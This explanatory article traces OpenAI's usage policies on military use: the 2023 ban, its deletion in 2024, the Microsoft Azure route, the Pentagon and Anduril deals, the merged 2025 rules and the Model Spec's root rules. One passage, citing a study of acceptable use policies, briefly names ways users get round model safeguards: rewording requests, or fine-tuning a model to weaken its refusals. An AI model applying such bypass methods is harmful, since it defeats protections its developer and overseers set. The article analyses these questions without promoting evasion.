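# OpenAI's usage policies and the rules on military use

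## What the usage policies are and how the military ban worked

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, publishes Usage Policies that set out what people may not do with its services. They apply both to people who use ChatGPT and to firms that build OpenAI's models into their own products, and they cover matters including fraud, gambling and weapons. On 10 January 2024, OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" from the list of disallowed uses. It later signed agreements with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. The company merged its rules into a single set in October 2025, published principles for national security work in July 2026, and cited those principles in a revision of the Usage Policies that took effect on 20 November 2026.

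### Rules for users, rules for models, and contracts

Many AI developers have a similar document, usually called an "acceptable use policy". In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and counted 127 distinct restrictions. OpenAI's policy had 46, one of the highest counts. OpenAI was also one of only seven developers that expressly banned weapons-related content. These policies have legal force because developers write them into contracts or licences. Developers also publish model cards, fact sheets that may list uses for which a model is unsuitable, but Klyman points out that these are not enforceable contracts.

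OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), the agreement that companies accepted when they signed up in the last months of the military ban, incorporated the Usage Policies by reference. Customers promised not to use the services in breach of the policies and not to let their end users do so. OpenAI could suspend access or end the agreement for "repeated or material violations", after making reasonable efforts to notify the customer and give it a chance to fix the problem. If a customer's breach led to a third-party claim, the customer also had to cover OpenAI's costs. Outsiders had no say under the agreement, and OpenAI decided whether to act on a breach.

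OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) and *Usage policies* (2026) both allow the company to cut off users who break the rules, but neither commits it to doing so. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI might ask a user to make changes if it found a violation, and could suspend or close the account for repeated or serious violations. The 2026 version says that OpenAI will monitor use, that people who break the rules may lose access or face "other penalties", and that users can appeal decisions they think are mistaken. OpenAI may also withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else.

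Klyman doubts that this kind of enforcement is very effective. Users can get round a model's safeguards by rewording a request or retraining the model on examples that weaken its refusals. Klyman expects the rules to work better on companies, which worry about legal risk, than on individuals. A defence ministry fits neither category well, because it has cautious lawyers but also the buying power to ask for different terms.

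The Usage Policies cover users' conduct. A separate OpenAI document, the Model Spec, sets out how the company's models should behave, including what they should refuse. The Intercept (2026) reports that the consumer version of ChatGPT declined to help rank targets for drone strikes. A refusal can stop a request even when nobody at OpenAI is watching. But a user can also break the Usage Policies with text that the model is willing to write. For example, a supply form for an army appears harmless, even if the rules prohibit military customers.

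Large customers can negotiate their own terms on top of this. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to permit "all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. Such a term, now better known as "all lawful purposes", would prevent OpenAI from forbidding a lawful use that it or its staff found unacceptable. An individual contract can also change what happens after a breach. Under the standard business terms of 2023, a breach could lead to suspension. In a June 2026 letter citing its Usage Policies, the Model Spec and its Pentagon agreement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it would work with the Pentagon to remediate any noncompliant activity it found.

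### From reviewing applications to watching traffic

OpenAI began selling access to its models in 2020 through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to a model and receive text back. OpenAI then required a "production review" before any application could go live. Its staff asked how risky and how open-ended the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were. The company cut off uses that it found to cause, or to be intended to cause, physical, emotional or psychological harm. OpenAI stated on a request form that it typically replied within two business days with an approval, further questions or, in some cases, a refusal. According to Packt's *Understanding use case guidelines*, part of a handbook on GPT-3, the only way to know whether OpenAI would allow an application was to go through the review.

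The changelog that OpenAI keeps at the foot of its Usage Policies records how this system gave way to another one. These are the entries that matter most here:

| Date | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 12 March 2021 | Added detailed case-by-case requirements |
| 15 November 2021 | Added content guidelines; renamed the "Use case guidelines" as "Usage guidelines" |
| 9 March 2022 | Reorganised the document as "App Review" |
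| 7 June 2022 | Sorted applications into categories, each with its own requirements |
| 25 October 2022 | Let developers go ahead after submitting an application, without waiting for approval |
| 9 November 2022 | Ended the registration of applications; turned to automated and manual monitoring |
| 15 February 2023 | Combined the use-case and content policies into one set of usage policies |

In November 2021 the company also dropped the waiting list for GPT-3, its main language model at the time, though it still reviewed applications before launch. The announcement by OpenAI (2021) listed nine categories of content that users could not knowingly generate: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult material, political content, spam, deception and malware. The list did not mention weapons or war, and its entry on violence covered content that promoted or glorified violence or celebrated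 the suffering of others.

OpenAI ended the reviews a year later. A user of its developer forum copied the company's reasoning into the thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, which said that monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and reduce "up-front friction for developers". In March 2023 a spokesperson described the new system to TechCrunch as "a post-hoc detection system", in which OpenAI watched the traffic from applications and investigated those that looked problematic. The old queue had been slow, and the new system could take on far more customers. It also meant that OpenAI no longer asked every developer who the end users would be. A defence contractor could now build on the API without first describing its product to OpenAI, which would have to recognise a military use from the traffic.

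### The wording of 2023

In February 2023, OpenAI merged its rules about kinds of product with its rules about kinds of text. In the combined list, the entries under the heading "Activity that has high risk of physical harm" included "Weapons development" and "Military and warfare". *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reproduces these entries in an appendix. A separate heading, "High risk government decision-making", covered law enforcement and criminal justice, and migration and asylum.

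It is uncertain when OpenAI first listed warfare. The earliest dated text to quote the words is The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (8 May 2023). The changelog has no entry about military use, but its February 2023 entry mentions "more specific guidance" on industries that OpenAI considered high risk, so that revision is the most likely origin. The November 2021 list doesn't mention military use, but it dealt with content. OpenAI kept its disallowed uses in a different part of the guidelines, and an earlier version of that part could have named the military. OpenAI researchers were already concerned about military use in 2022, when they and the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf co-wrote a paper that flagged the risk.

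The phrase "military and warfare" could be read in two ways. It could bar armed forces from any use, even for paperwork, or, read with its heading, only bar military activity with a high risk of physical harm. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*, published in January 2024 when OpenAI removed the words, took the broader view, that the text would seemingly have ruled out any official use by the Defense Department. The grammar favours this reading, because "including" makes warfare an example of high-risk activity, with no separate test of whether a particular use is dangerous.

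OpenAI had an early chance to clarify its rules on military use. In March 2023, Phillip Chudoba, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, spoke at an intelligence conference near Washington. The agency analyses maps and satellite images for the US military and spy agencies, and Chudoba expected it to combine its data with "ChatGPT sort of stuff" to predict things that a human analyst might not have thought of. The Intercept asked OpenAI whether its rules allowed this. Sam Altman, the chief executive, passed the question to a spokesperson, Alex Beck, who would not comment on Chudoba's remarks. When asked how OpenAI would enforce the policy in this case, Beck sent a link to the policy and declined to say more.

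Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, took the episode as a sign of "the weakness of leaving it to companies to police themselves". This slightly overstates the case, since Chudoba had described a hope and OpenAI had no breach to punish yet. But OpenAI's refusal to answer left military customers to guess which reading it held. The Intercept found that, by January 2024, custom chatbots OpenAI offered on ChatGPT suggested that US military personnel were already using it to speed up paperwork, which broke the rules on the wide reading.

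### The route through Microsoft

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, also sold access to OpenAI's models through its cloud platform, Azure. On 7 June 2023, while OpenAI's military ban was in force, Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Offers OpenAI’s GPT-4 Model to US Government Customers* (2023) reported that GPT-4 and GPT-3 would now be available to users of Azure Government, the version of the platform for US public bodies. Microsoft had built a secure route from its government cloud to the models, which ran in its commercial cloud. Azure Government's customers included the Defense Department. An official at the department's Defense Technical Information Center, which gathers and shares military research, confirmed in Data Center Knowledge's version of the story that the center would be experimenting with the models.

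In March 2026, days after OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in 2023. According to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the service became available to the US government in 2023 and was subject to Microsoft's terms of service, but did not say exactly when the Pentagon gained access. The spokesperson added that the service was not approved for top secret work until 2025. That fits Microsoft's announcement in April 2025 that extended the service to all levels of government classification (Microsoft, 2025).

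"Workaround" is a strong word for this because it suggests secrecy. Microsoft had announced the offer publicly, and a defence official had confirmed the plan to experiment that same week. That confirmation is also better evidence for the central claim than unnamed sources speaking almost three years later. A research centre trying out a language model is some way from using one on a battlefield, though the ban, read broadly, made no exception for it.

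Whether the tests broke OpenAI's rules depends on what made those rules binding. OpenAI had said they "apply to all users of OpenAI's models, tools, and services", which would include an official trying GPT-4 on Azure. But the rules were binding through an agreement with OpenAI, and Azure customers had their agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft told The Intercept in 2024 that its own usage policies would apply if the Pentagon used any OpenAI tool through a Microsoft contract.

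Klyman describes the same weakness across the industry. Cloud companies have their own use policies, which do not match those of the developers whose models they sell. They would need separate checks to enforce each developer's rules, and Klyman found little evidence that they had built them. A developer could write its restrictions into its contract with the cloud company, but Klyman found it unclear how far such contracts altered the public rules. Until its November 2026 revision, OpenAI did not require platforms to get its approval before giving others direct access to its models.

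Meanwhile, Microsoft was proposing uses much closer to combat. In October 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI both gave presentations at a US Space Force training seminar on AI in Los Angeles. One of Microsoft's slides listed using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to create images for training battle management systems, which commanders use to follow a fight and coordinate artillery, air strikes and troop movements. For example, large numbers of generated images of airstrips could help train such a system to recognise real ones. When The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) made the slides public in April 2024, Microsoft replied that this was only a potential use and that it had not begun the work. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeous, said that the company had no part in the pitch, had sold no tools to the Defense Department, and had "no evidence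 that OpenAI models have been used in this capacity".

OpenAI's statement that it had no evidence offers only modest assurance, because the company relied on monitoring to find breaches and its reseller applied different rules. OpenAI gave similar answers after the ban ended. In October 2024, The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024) revealed that US Africa Command was buying Azure services that included OpenAI's tools. OpenAI answered that it had no partnership with the command and referred questions to Microsoft. Israel's military had also bought OpenAI's models through Azure, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI denied having a partnership with that military too, and pointed to its rule against using its products to develop weapons. The denials were accurate enough about OpenAI's own contracts, but both buyers had bought from Microsoft.

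## The January 2024 removal of the military ban and the first defence partnerships

On 10 January 2024, OpenAI replaced its list of disallowed uses with a short set of rules for everyone and separate rules for people who built on its models. The new rules no longer contained the words "military and warfare". OpenAI's changelog entry for that day states only that the company had updated the policies "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". A memo on the rewrite from Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms, also left out the deletion and described the rules for everyone as the old restrictions rephrased, with added examples (Bai, 2024, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*). The change went mostly unnoticed until The Intercept reported it on 12 January, according to Palazzolo in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*.

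### The old and new wording

| Subject | February 2023 text | January 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | "Military and warfare" | Deleted |
| Weapons | "Weapons development" | "develop or use weapons" |
| Injury and damage | "Activity that has high risk of physical harm" | "injure others or destroy property" |
| Computer security | "Generation of malware" | "unauthorized activities that violate the security of any service or system" |
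| Law | "Illegal activity" | "Comply with applicable laws" |

OpenAI opened its new universal rules, as reproduced on the website WiredWhite, by offering users "flexibility" to use its services as they saw fit, so long as they complied with the law and did not harm themselves or others. The weapons rule then appeared as an example of prohibited harm.

OpenAI kept its ban on weapons development and extended it to weapons use. The old text would have covered an army's use of weapons under "military and warfare", so the extension made up for part of that entry's deletion. The new wording did not cover an army's other work, such as planning, logistics, intelligence and training.

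### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI first said it had rewritten the policies to make them easier to read. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, since everyday users could now build GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT. "Don't harm others", Felix wrote, was "broad yet easily grasped". He would not say whether this rule covered all military use, but confirmed that it barred everyone, including the military, from using OpenAI's technology to develop weapons or injure people.

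Felix mentioned national security only in a later email, writing that OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission" and citing a plan to build cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a statement to Engadget for *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*, the company said the tools would protect open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. It added that it "was not clear" whether the word "military" in the old policy would have allowed such work.

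On 16 January, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, gave a slightly different account. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024), she called the old rule "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" and said many people thought it ruled out uses that OpenAI wanted to see. She also mentioned early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans.

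A blanket prohibition would have left little doubt that a Pentagon agency was covered, so Makanju's description supports the broad reading of the 2023 text, as a ban on any military use. The recollection of Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, also supports it. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, she recalls "a complete prohibition on military use" when she joined the company in 2021. That would make the rule older than the February 2023 revision, though she does not quote its wording.

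OpenAI still had a point about harmless projects. The DARPA work was part of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to find software that automatically repairs vulnerabilities, which DARPA had announced in 2023 while the ban was in force. Few people who worried about AI in warfare would have objected to this work. But OpenAI could have kept the ban and written an exception for defensive cybersecurity or veterans' health. Deleting the ban also opened the way to other kinds of military work.

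### What the critics objected to

Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who co-wrote the 2022 paper, told The Intercept that the new policy put legality ahead of safety. She said the old policy had plainly disallowed weapons development and warfare, while the new one "emphasizes flexibility and compliance with the law", and both activities are lawful to various extents. Her reading is only partly right, because OpenAI also required users to avoid harm and listed developing weapons as an example. Even a fully licensed arms manufacturer would have broken that rule. But for military work that involved neither weapons nor injury, the law was now the main limit.

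Khlaaf also worried about reliability. Language models invent facts and reproduce biases, and she expected their use in war to make operations less precise and kill more civilians. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, had raised similar doubts in November 2023, cautioning that most current AI offerings "aren't yet technically mature enough" to meet the department's ethical principles. Unreliability is a much stronger argument against letting a chatbot choose targets than against letting it fill in forms.

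Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University and a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, thought the policy's shift from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left room for OpenAI to support "operational infrastructures", including the command and control systems through which armies pass information and orders. She thought it would be "disingenuous" for a company to supply such systems while claiming to have no part in weapons.

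OpenAI has a partial answer in the text, since a tool that picks targets arguably helps to "injure others" even if it is not itself a weapon. But Suchman had found a real gap, because OpenAI did not say how close to the injury a tool had to be. For example, a model might summarise drone footage for an analyst, who writes a report for an officer, who orders a strike. The old wording covered the analyst's use of the model. Under the new wording, OpenAI could argue that this use was allowed or that it was prohibited.

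Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute objected to the timing, because militaries were using AI systems "in the targeting of civilians in Gaza". She also called the new language vague and asked how OpenAI intended to enforce it. Enforcement had already been uncertain, as the company's silence in 2023 about the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had shown. But the rewrite made breaches harder for outsiders to detect. A journalist who found an army using ChatGPT would now also have to learn what the army was using it for, whereas any use by an army had been a breach if the old rule was read broadly.

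### Paperwork and cyber defence under both texts

A supply sergeant who used ChatGPT to order boots would have broken the 2023 rules on a broad reading, but not on a narrow one that covered only dangerous activity. The 2024 text clearly allowed this use. Ordering artillery shells is a less certain case, because OpenAI had banned developing and using weapons but had not mentioned buying them. The Intercept gave procurement orders as an example of the "killing-adjacent tasks" that a language model could help with.

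Cyber defence is a similar case. The old rule, read broadly, barred a military programmer from asking a model to find and repair a flaw in the army's own servers, simply because the programmer worked for the army. The new rule allowed it, because the army owned the servers and had authorised the work. But the same model can also find flaws in an enemy's network. OpenAI prohibited "unauthorized" breaches of security without saying whose authorisation mattered. A government that orders a cyberattack has in one sense authorised it, though the more natural reading is that the network's owner has to agree, in which case the rule barred the attack.

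OpenAI was therefore right that the old word had ruled out harmless uses, and the new text handled those well. The new text gave much less guidance on tasks closer to combat.

### The October 2024 statement

During 2024, OpenAI began to look for defence customers. *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) reported that the company had partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps the US government buy from private companies, in the hope of winning Pentagon work. OpenAI also hired its new chief information security officer from Palantir, a data company with many military contracts. Lazzaro accepted that this could be an ordinary hire, but saw a "slippery slope" in a company seeking military uses that it had forbidden a year earlier. Like Suchman, Lazzaro pointed out that models could support deadly operations without functioning as weapons.

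On 24 October 2024, a week after Lazzaro's article, the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security. OpenAI (2024) responded the same day by setting out its own approach. The company described its work with DARPA, a bioscience partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the US Agency for International Development's use of ChatGPT to reduce administrative work. It said its technology could in future help with scientific research, logistics, translation and summarisation, and with studying and reducing civilian harm.

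OpenAI restated its rule that nobody could use its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. It had also set up a formal process for national security work, in which its product policy and national security teams assessed each proposed use against the company's policies and four values: democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability.

This partly answered Myers West's question about enforcement, because staff would now review a proposal before work began, much as they had once reviewed every application. But the four values are too general for an outsider to predict the outcome. For example, OpenAI described safety as protecting people from harm, which both supporters and opponents of a missile defence system could cite. "Logistics" is just as broad, since it includes moving ammunition as well as food.

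Shoker, whom OpenAI often asked for feedback on its military rules, later called the 2024 policy language "light on specifics, to put it mildly". In Shoker's view, AI companies keep such policies vague and change them often so their leaders can preserve "optionality". Shoker offered this as an opinion based on public reporting and did not reveal internal discussions.

### Anduril and defence against drones

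On 4 December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American weapons manufacturer. The companies planned to combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's defence systems and its Lattice software platform. According to the announcement in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), the aim was to protect US and allied personnel from attacks by "unmanned drones and other aerial devices". The companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations so that the combined system could "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024), which described anti-drone systems as the initial focus.

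According to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*, OpenAI's leaders defended the deal to staff by stressing that it concerned only defensive systems. The usage rules did not distinguish between defence and attack. Responding to a drone can mean shooting it down, which under a literal reading of the rules uses a weapon and destroys property. OpenAI could have argued that the rule was about harm and that stopping an attack prevents harm. That reading is reasonable, but it would turn the flat ban on weapons into a judgement about who is defending themselves, and armies describe many weapons as defensive.

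Employees raised similar doubts on internal forums on the day of the announcement. In messages that The Washington Post saw, some asked how OpenAI would stop the technology from being used against crewed aircraft or for other military purposes. One accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer, and another worried about OpenAI's reputation. Other employees supported the partnership.

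Executives replied that democratically elected governments needed access to advanced technology because authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless. Sam Altman said OpenAI was proud to help protect people who risk their lives for the country. Some employees countered that the United States also arms authoritarian allies. This weakened the executives' case, since selling only to a democracy does not control where its weapons end up. The executives had also not fully answered the question about other targets. The announcement covered "other aerial devices" as well as drones, and The Decoder noted that Anduril was itself developing autonomous drones capable of lethal attacks.

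Shoker advises caution when a company says its technology has no "offensive" use. Google made a similar claim in 2018 about Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which it supplied object-detection software. Shoker's own example is a later Pentagon trial involving drone swarms, which used an OpenAI model to turn speech into digital commands. Whether this broke the weapons rule depends on whether the model counts as part of the weapon or as a separate tool. The Anduril partnership raised the same question, because a drone defence system has to detect and assess a target before it can fire.

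### The June 2025 Pentagon award

In April 2025, at an event with Paul Nakasone, an OpenAI board member and former head of the National Security Agency, Altman said that the company was proud to do defence work and did "really want to engage in national security areas", reports OODA Loop's *OpenAI wins $200 million U.S. defense contract*. Two months later, OpenAI received the first contract under its own name to appear on the Defense Department's website.

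The U.S. Department of Defense's official notice, *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), reports that its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded OpenAI a $200 million prototype agreement, with work estimated to finish in July 2026. OpenAI would develop prototypes for "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains". The department committed just under $2 million at signing, about 1% of the total. The two sides amended the award in 2026.

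OpenAI (2025) presented the award as a pilot and described the same work without the word "warfighting". The pilot was the first partnership under OpenAI for Government, a new programme that brought together the company's work for US public bodies. It would explore how AI could help the department "transform its administrative operations", such as by improving health care for service members and their families, simplifying how the department looks at data on programmes and purchases, and supporting "proactive cyber defense".

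"Warfighting" can cover work that doesn't involve firing weapons. Pentagon officials use the word freely, and Hicks had called the department's whole approach to innovation "warfighter-centric". In Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, an official at the AI office said the project would "prototype agentic workflows", meaning AI agents that carry out tasks with some independence. Breaking Defense compared them to virtual personal assistants for mundane work, which fits OpenAI's account. But the notice listed warfighting separately from enterprise work, the department's term for its business side, and all of OpenAI's examples except cyber defence were enterprise work.

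OpenAI said that every use under the award had to be consistent with its usage policies. An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that these policies prohibited "the development or use of weapons". That prohibition ruled out some warfighting projects, but it did not clearly rule out a planning tool or an intelligence summary for a combat unit. The old ban on "military and warfare" would have covered both, and Suchman had predicted that the new wording would allow this kind of support.

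Critics also repeated Khlaaf's concern about reliability. Some experts doubted that developers could ever stop language models from making things up. Defence officials had broadly approved the technology in December 2024 after studying it for almost 18 months, with technical safeguards and precautions. Parts of the armed forces were still wary, and the Marine Corps had told its personnel to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use".

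More than a year later, The Intercept learned through a freedom of information lawsuit that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", as Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. OpenAI said the phrase was not in the final signed version of the $200 million contract, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026).

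The request may have had a legitimate purpose, since a model built for the public may refuse questions about munitions that a soldier has good reason to ask. But a model that rarely refuses also provides less protection against misuse. The weapons rule would still formally apply, and OpenAI would have to rely more on its reviews and monitoring to enforce it. OpenAI addressed the wording of the contract but did not say how readily the models it supplied would refuse a request. Its new government programme did offer custom models for national security "on a limited basis".

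## The single rule set of October 2025, the Model Spec and the November 2026 revision

When the Pentagon made its $200 million award in June 2025, OpenAI's public rules still followed the January 2024 layout, with universal policies and further rules for people who built on its models. Companies building on the API had to follow both, but it was unclear whether the developer rules also bound ordinary ChatGPT users.

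OpenAI revised the universal policies once in this period, on 29 January 2025, "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws", according to its changelog. The entry doesn't name the laws, but they probably include the European Union's AI Act, because its first bans took effect four days later. Those bans cover practices such as social scoring and inferring employees' emotions, which also appear in OpenAI's later rules.

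On 29 October 2025, OpenAI replaced the separate lists with what it called "a universal set of policies" for all its products and services. The same rules now applied to armies, software companies and students.

### State uses under the four headings

OpenAI grouped the new rules under four headings: "Protect people", "Respect privacy", "Keep minors safe" and "Empower people". All except "Keep minors safe" include items that matter to governments.

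Under "Protect people", OpenAI prohibited "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE", an abbreviation for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The 2024 text had left open whether buying weapons was prohibited. Under the new wording, a supply officer could not use ChatGPT to order artillery shells, though this rule did not prevent orders for ordinary supplies such as boots. The mention of conventional weapons also made it harder to argue that the ban covered only weapons of mass destruction. The rule had no exception for defensive weapons, even though OpenAI had been working with Anduril on drone defence since December 2024.

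"Respect privacy" had the most to do with surveillance. OpenAI said customers could "never" use its services for real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, or for facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them. It also banned social scoring and predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personal traits. The EU's AI Act has similar bans but, unlike OpenAI's list, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

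A broader sentence under the same heading banned attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private information without their authorisation. Taken literally, this would rule out much of what intelligence agencies do, since they rarely ask the people they watch for permission. Yet OpenAI was also offering to approve some intelligence uses. It could follow both rules by approving only work such as translation or administration, but the text did not explain how the rules applied together.

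Under "Empower people", OpenAI prohibited "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The sensitive areas included national security, migration and law enforcement. A border agency could therefore use a model to summarise asylum files, but could not let it reject applicants on its own. OpenAI did not say how thorough the review had to be, so an official who approved hundreds of recommendations an hour would arguably have met the requirement.

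### The approval rule

The last item under "Protect people" banned use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". OpenAI had posted this rule by 3 October 2025, before it took effect and almost five months before the company announced its agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The changelog doesn't mention the rule, so it doesn't show whether an earlier version contained it. OpenAI had been reviewing national security proposals internally since at least October 2024, and the rule made that review a condition for customers.

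On paper, this was stricter than the January 2024 text, which let an army use ChatGPT for logistics without permission as long as it followed the rules on harm and weapons. Now an army needed OpenAI's permission for any use with a national security purpose. OpenAI had restored a general restriction on military work, but could lift it for customers it approved.

The rule made breaches even harder for outsiders to detect, because they now had to know both what a use was for and whether OpenAI had approved it. OpenAI did not define "national security purposes", so it was unclear whether running an army's payroll counted. The policy gave no criteria for approval and did not commit OpenAI to publishing its decisions.

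The text then stayed in place for a year. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, compared copies from 29 June and 26 July 2026 and found no material change. OpenAI published its National Security Principles on 8 July without changing the Usage Policies.

### The dispute over legal and medical advice

In autumn 2025, a rule unrelated to governments drew more public attention. OpenAI had prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a suitably qualified professional took part. A claim spread online that the ban was new and that ChatGPT would stop answering legal and medical questions.

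OpenAI denied it, saying that the update reinforced existing safeguards and that ChatGPT would still offer general information on health, law and finance, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Clarifies ChatGPT Rules*. *Next Steps For Orgs. Amid Updated OpenAI Usage Policies* (Moylan and Chestler, 2025), a commentary for the legal news service Law360, also described the change as a clarification that OpenAI's tools do not replace regulated professional advice.

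OpenAI was right that the restriction was old. Its 2023 rules had disallowed tailored legal advice that no qualified person had reviewed, and in January 2024 it had put a similar limit on developers. But the 2024 rule was addressed to companies building products, such as a legal chatbot. Once OpenAI merged it into a list for everyone, "provision" of advice could also describe ChatGPT answering a tenant's question about a lease.

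OpenAI fixed this in November 2026. The rule now covers "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice", so it no longer appears to apply to people who ask about their own problems. OpenAI also banned users from claiming or implying that the AI holds professional credentials.

### What the Model Spec adds

Usage Policies only work if customers obey them or OpenAI catches those who do not. *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which OpenAI published in February 2026, criticised other AI labs for relying on such policies as their "primary safeguards" in national security work. The Model Spec covers how the model itself should respond to a request.

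The Model Spec of 27 October 2025 ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). "Root" rules rank highest, and no message to the model can override them, even one from OpenAI. "System" rules come next, and OpenAI can vary them between products or groups of users. Instructions from developers follow, then those from users, and finally guidelines that the context of a conversation can override.

The document opens with commitments that OpenAI calls "red-line principles", a separate list from the three red lines of February 2026. OpenAI promises that its models "should never be used to facilitate critical and high severity harms". Three of its examples are particularly relevant to armed forces and spy agencies:

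- **Violence.** OpenAI lists war crimes, genocide and torture, among others. All of these are crimes, so it is unclear whether "acts of violence" also covers lawful combat.
- **Weapons.** The examples are cyber, biological and nuclear weapons. The list does not mention conventional weapons, which the Usage Policies do.
- **Mass surveillance.** OpenAI rules this out without limiting it to surveillance at home. Its red line of February 2026 covers only "mass domestic surveillance".

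Under a more specific root rule, the model should not provide "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illicit or could harm people or property, including any steps for making, obtaining or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI applies the same rule to ordinary explosives. In one example, a user asks how to build a remotely detonated bomb, and the model declines. Another root rule bars the model from answering requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online.

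OpenAI makes the commitments in the Model Spec and trains its models to follow the rules. Customers don't have to sign it, but developers and users are limited to what the model will do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Spec describes "the model, not the entire product", and that the usage policies and monitoring complement it. The company usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and concedes that they do not yet fully follow it. A model may break a root rule, and so miss OpenAI's target, without its user having done anything wrong.

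The Spec's wording appears to cover models built for governments. OpenAI makes its opening commitments "across all deployments of our models" and describes root rules as fixed for every instance of a model. If so, OpenAI could relax system rules for the Pentagon but not root rules. It also cited the Spec in its June 2026 letter about the Pentagon agreement. But the Spec is a public statement of intent that OpenAI can rewrite. In March 2026, OpenAI released test scenarios to measure how well its models follow the Spec, but outsiders cannot run them on a model inside a classified network.

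### When the policy and the model disagree

If an intelligence analyst pastes a captured bomb-making manual into ChatGPT for translation, and OpenAI has not approved the work, the request breaks the Usage Policies because it serves an intelligence purpose. The model should still translate the manual, because the Model Spec allows it to translate or summarise dangerous text that a user supplies, on the grounds that the user already has the text.

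Suppose OpenAI has approved the analyst's work, and the analyst asks the model to reconstruct the missing page. The model should still refuse, because under the same rule it must not "create or infer missing parts" of such material. This is a root rule, so neither the analyst nor the agency can override it with an instruction.

OpenAI accepts that the Model Spec and the Usage Policies will sometimes differ. Under the Spec, the model should refuse to help someone get away with shoplifting but explain common methods to a shopkeeper who wants to prevent it. If a thief poses as a shopkeeper, OpenAI calls this "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and can act against the thief's account under the Usage Policies. This division is sensible because the model cannot check who is asking, but it means that getting an answer from the model is not evidence that the use is allowed.

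### How OpenAI has revised the two documents

OpenAI has revised the Usage Policies and the Model Spec at similar times, but apparently not as a pair. It issued the October 2025 Spec two days before the merged Usage Policies took effect. In 2026 it posted the new Usage Policies on 21 October and a new Spec on 29 October. It also updated the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, when the Usage Policies did not change. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August update dealt with matters such as teenagers' relationships with chatbots and how the model handles false premises. The Spec refers to the Usage Policies by name, while the October 2025 policies only linked to an introduction to the Spec.

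The latest Model Spec organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* justifies this approach on the grounds that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

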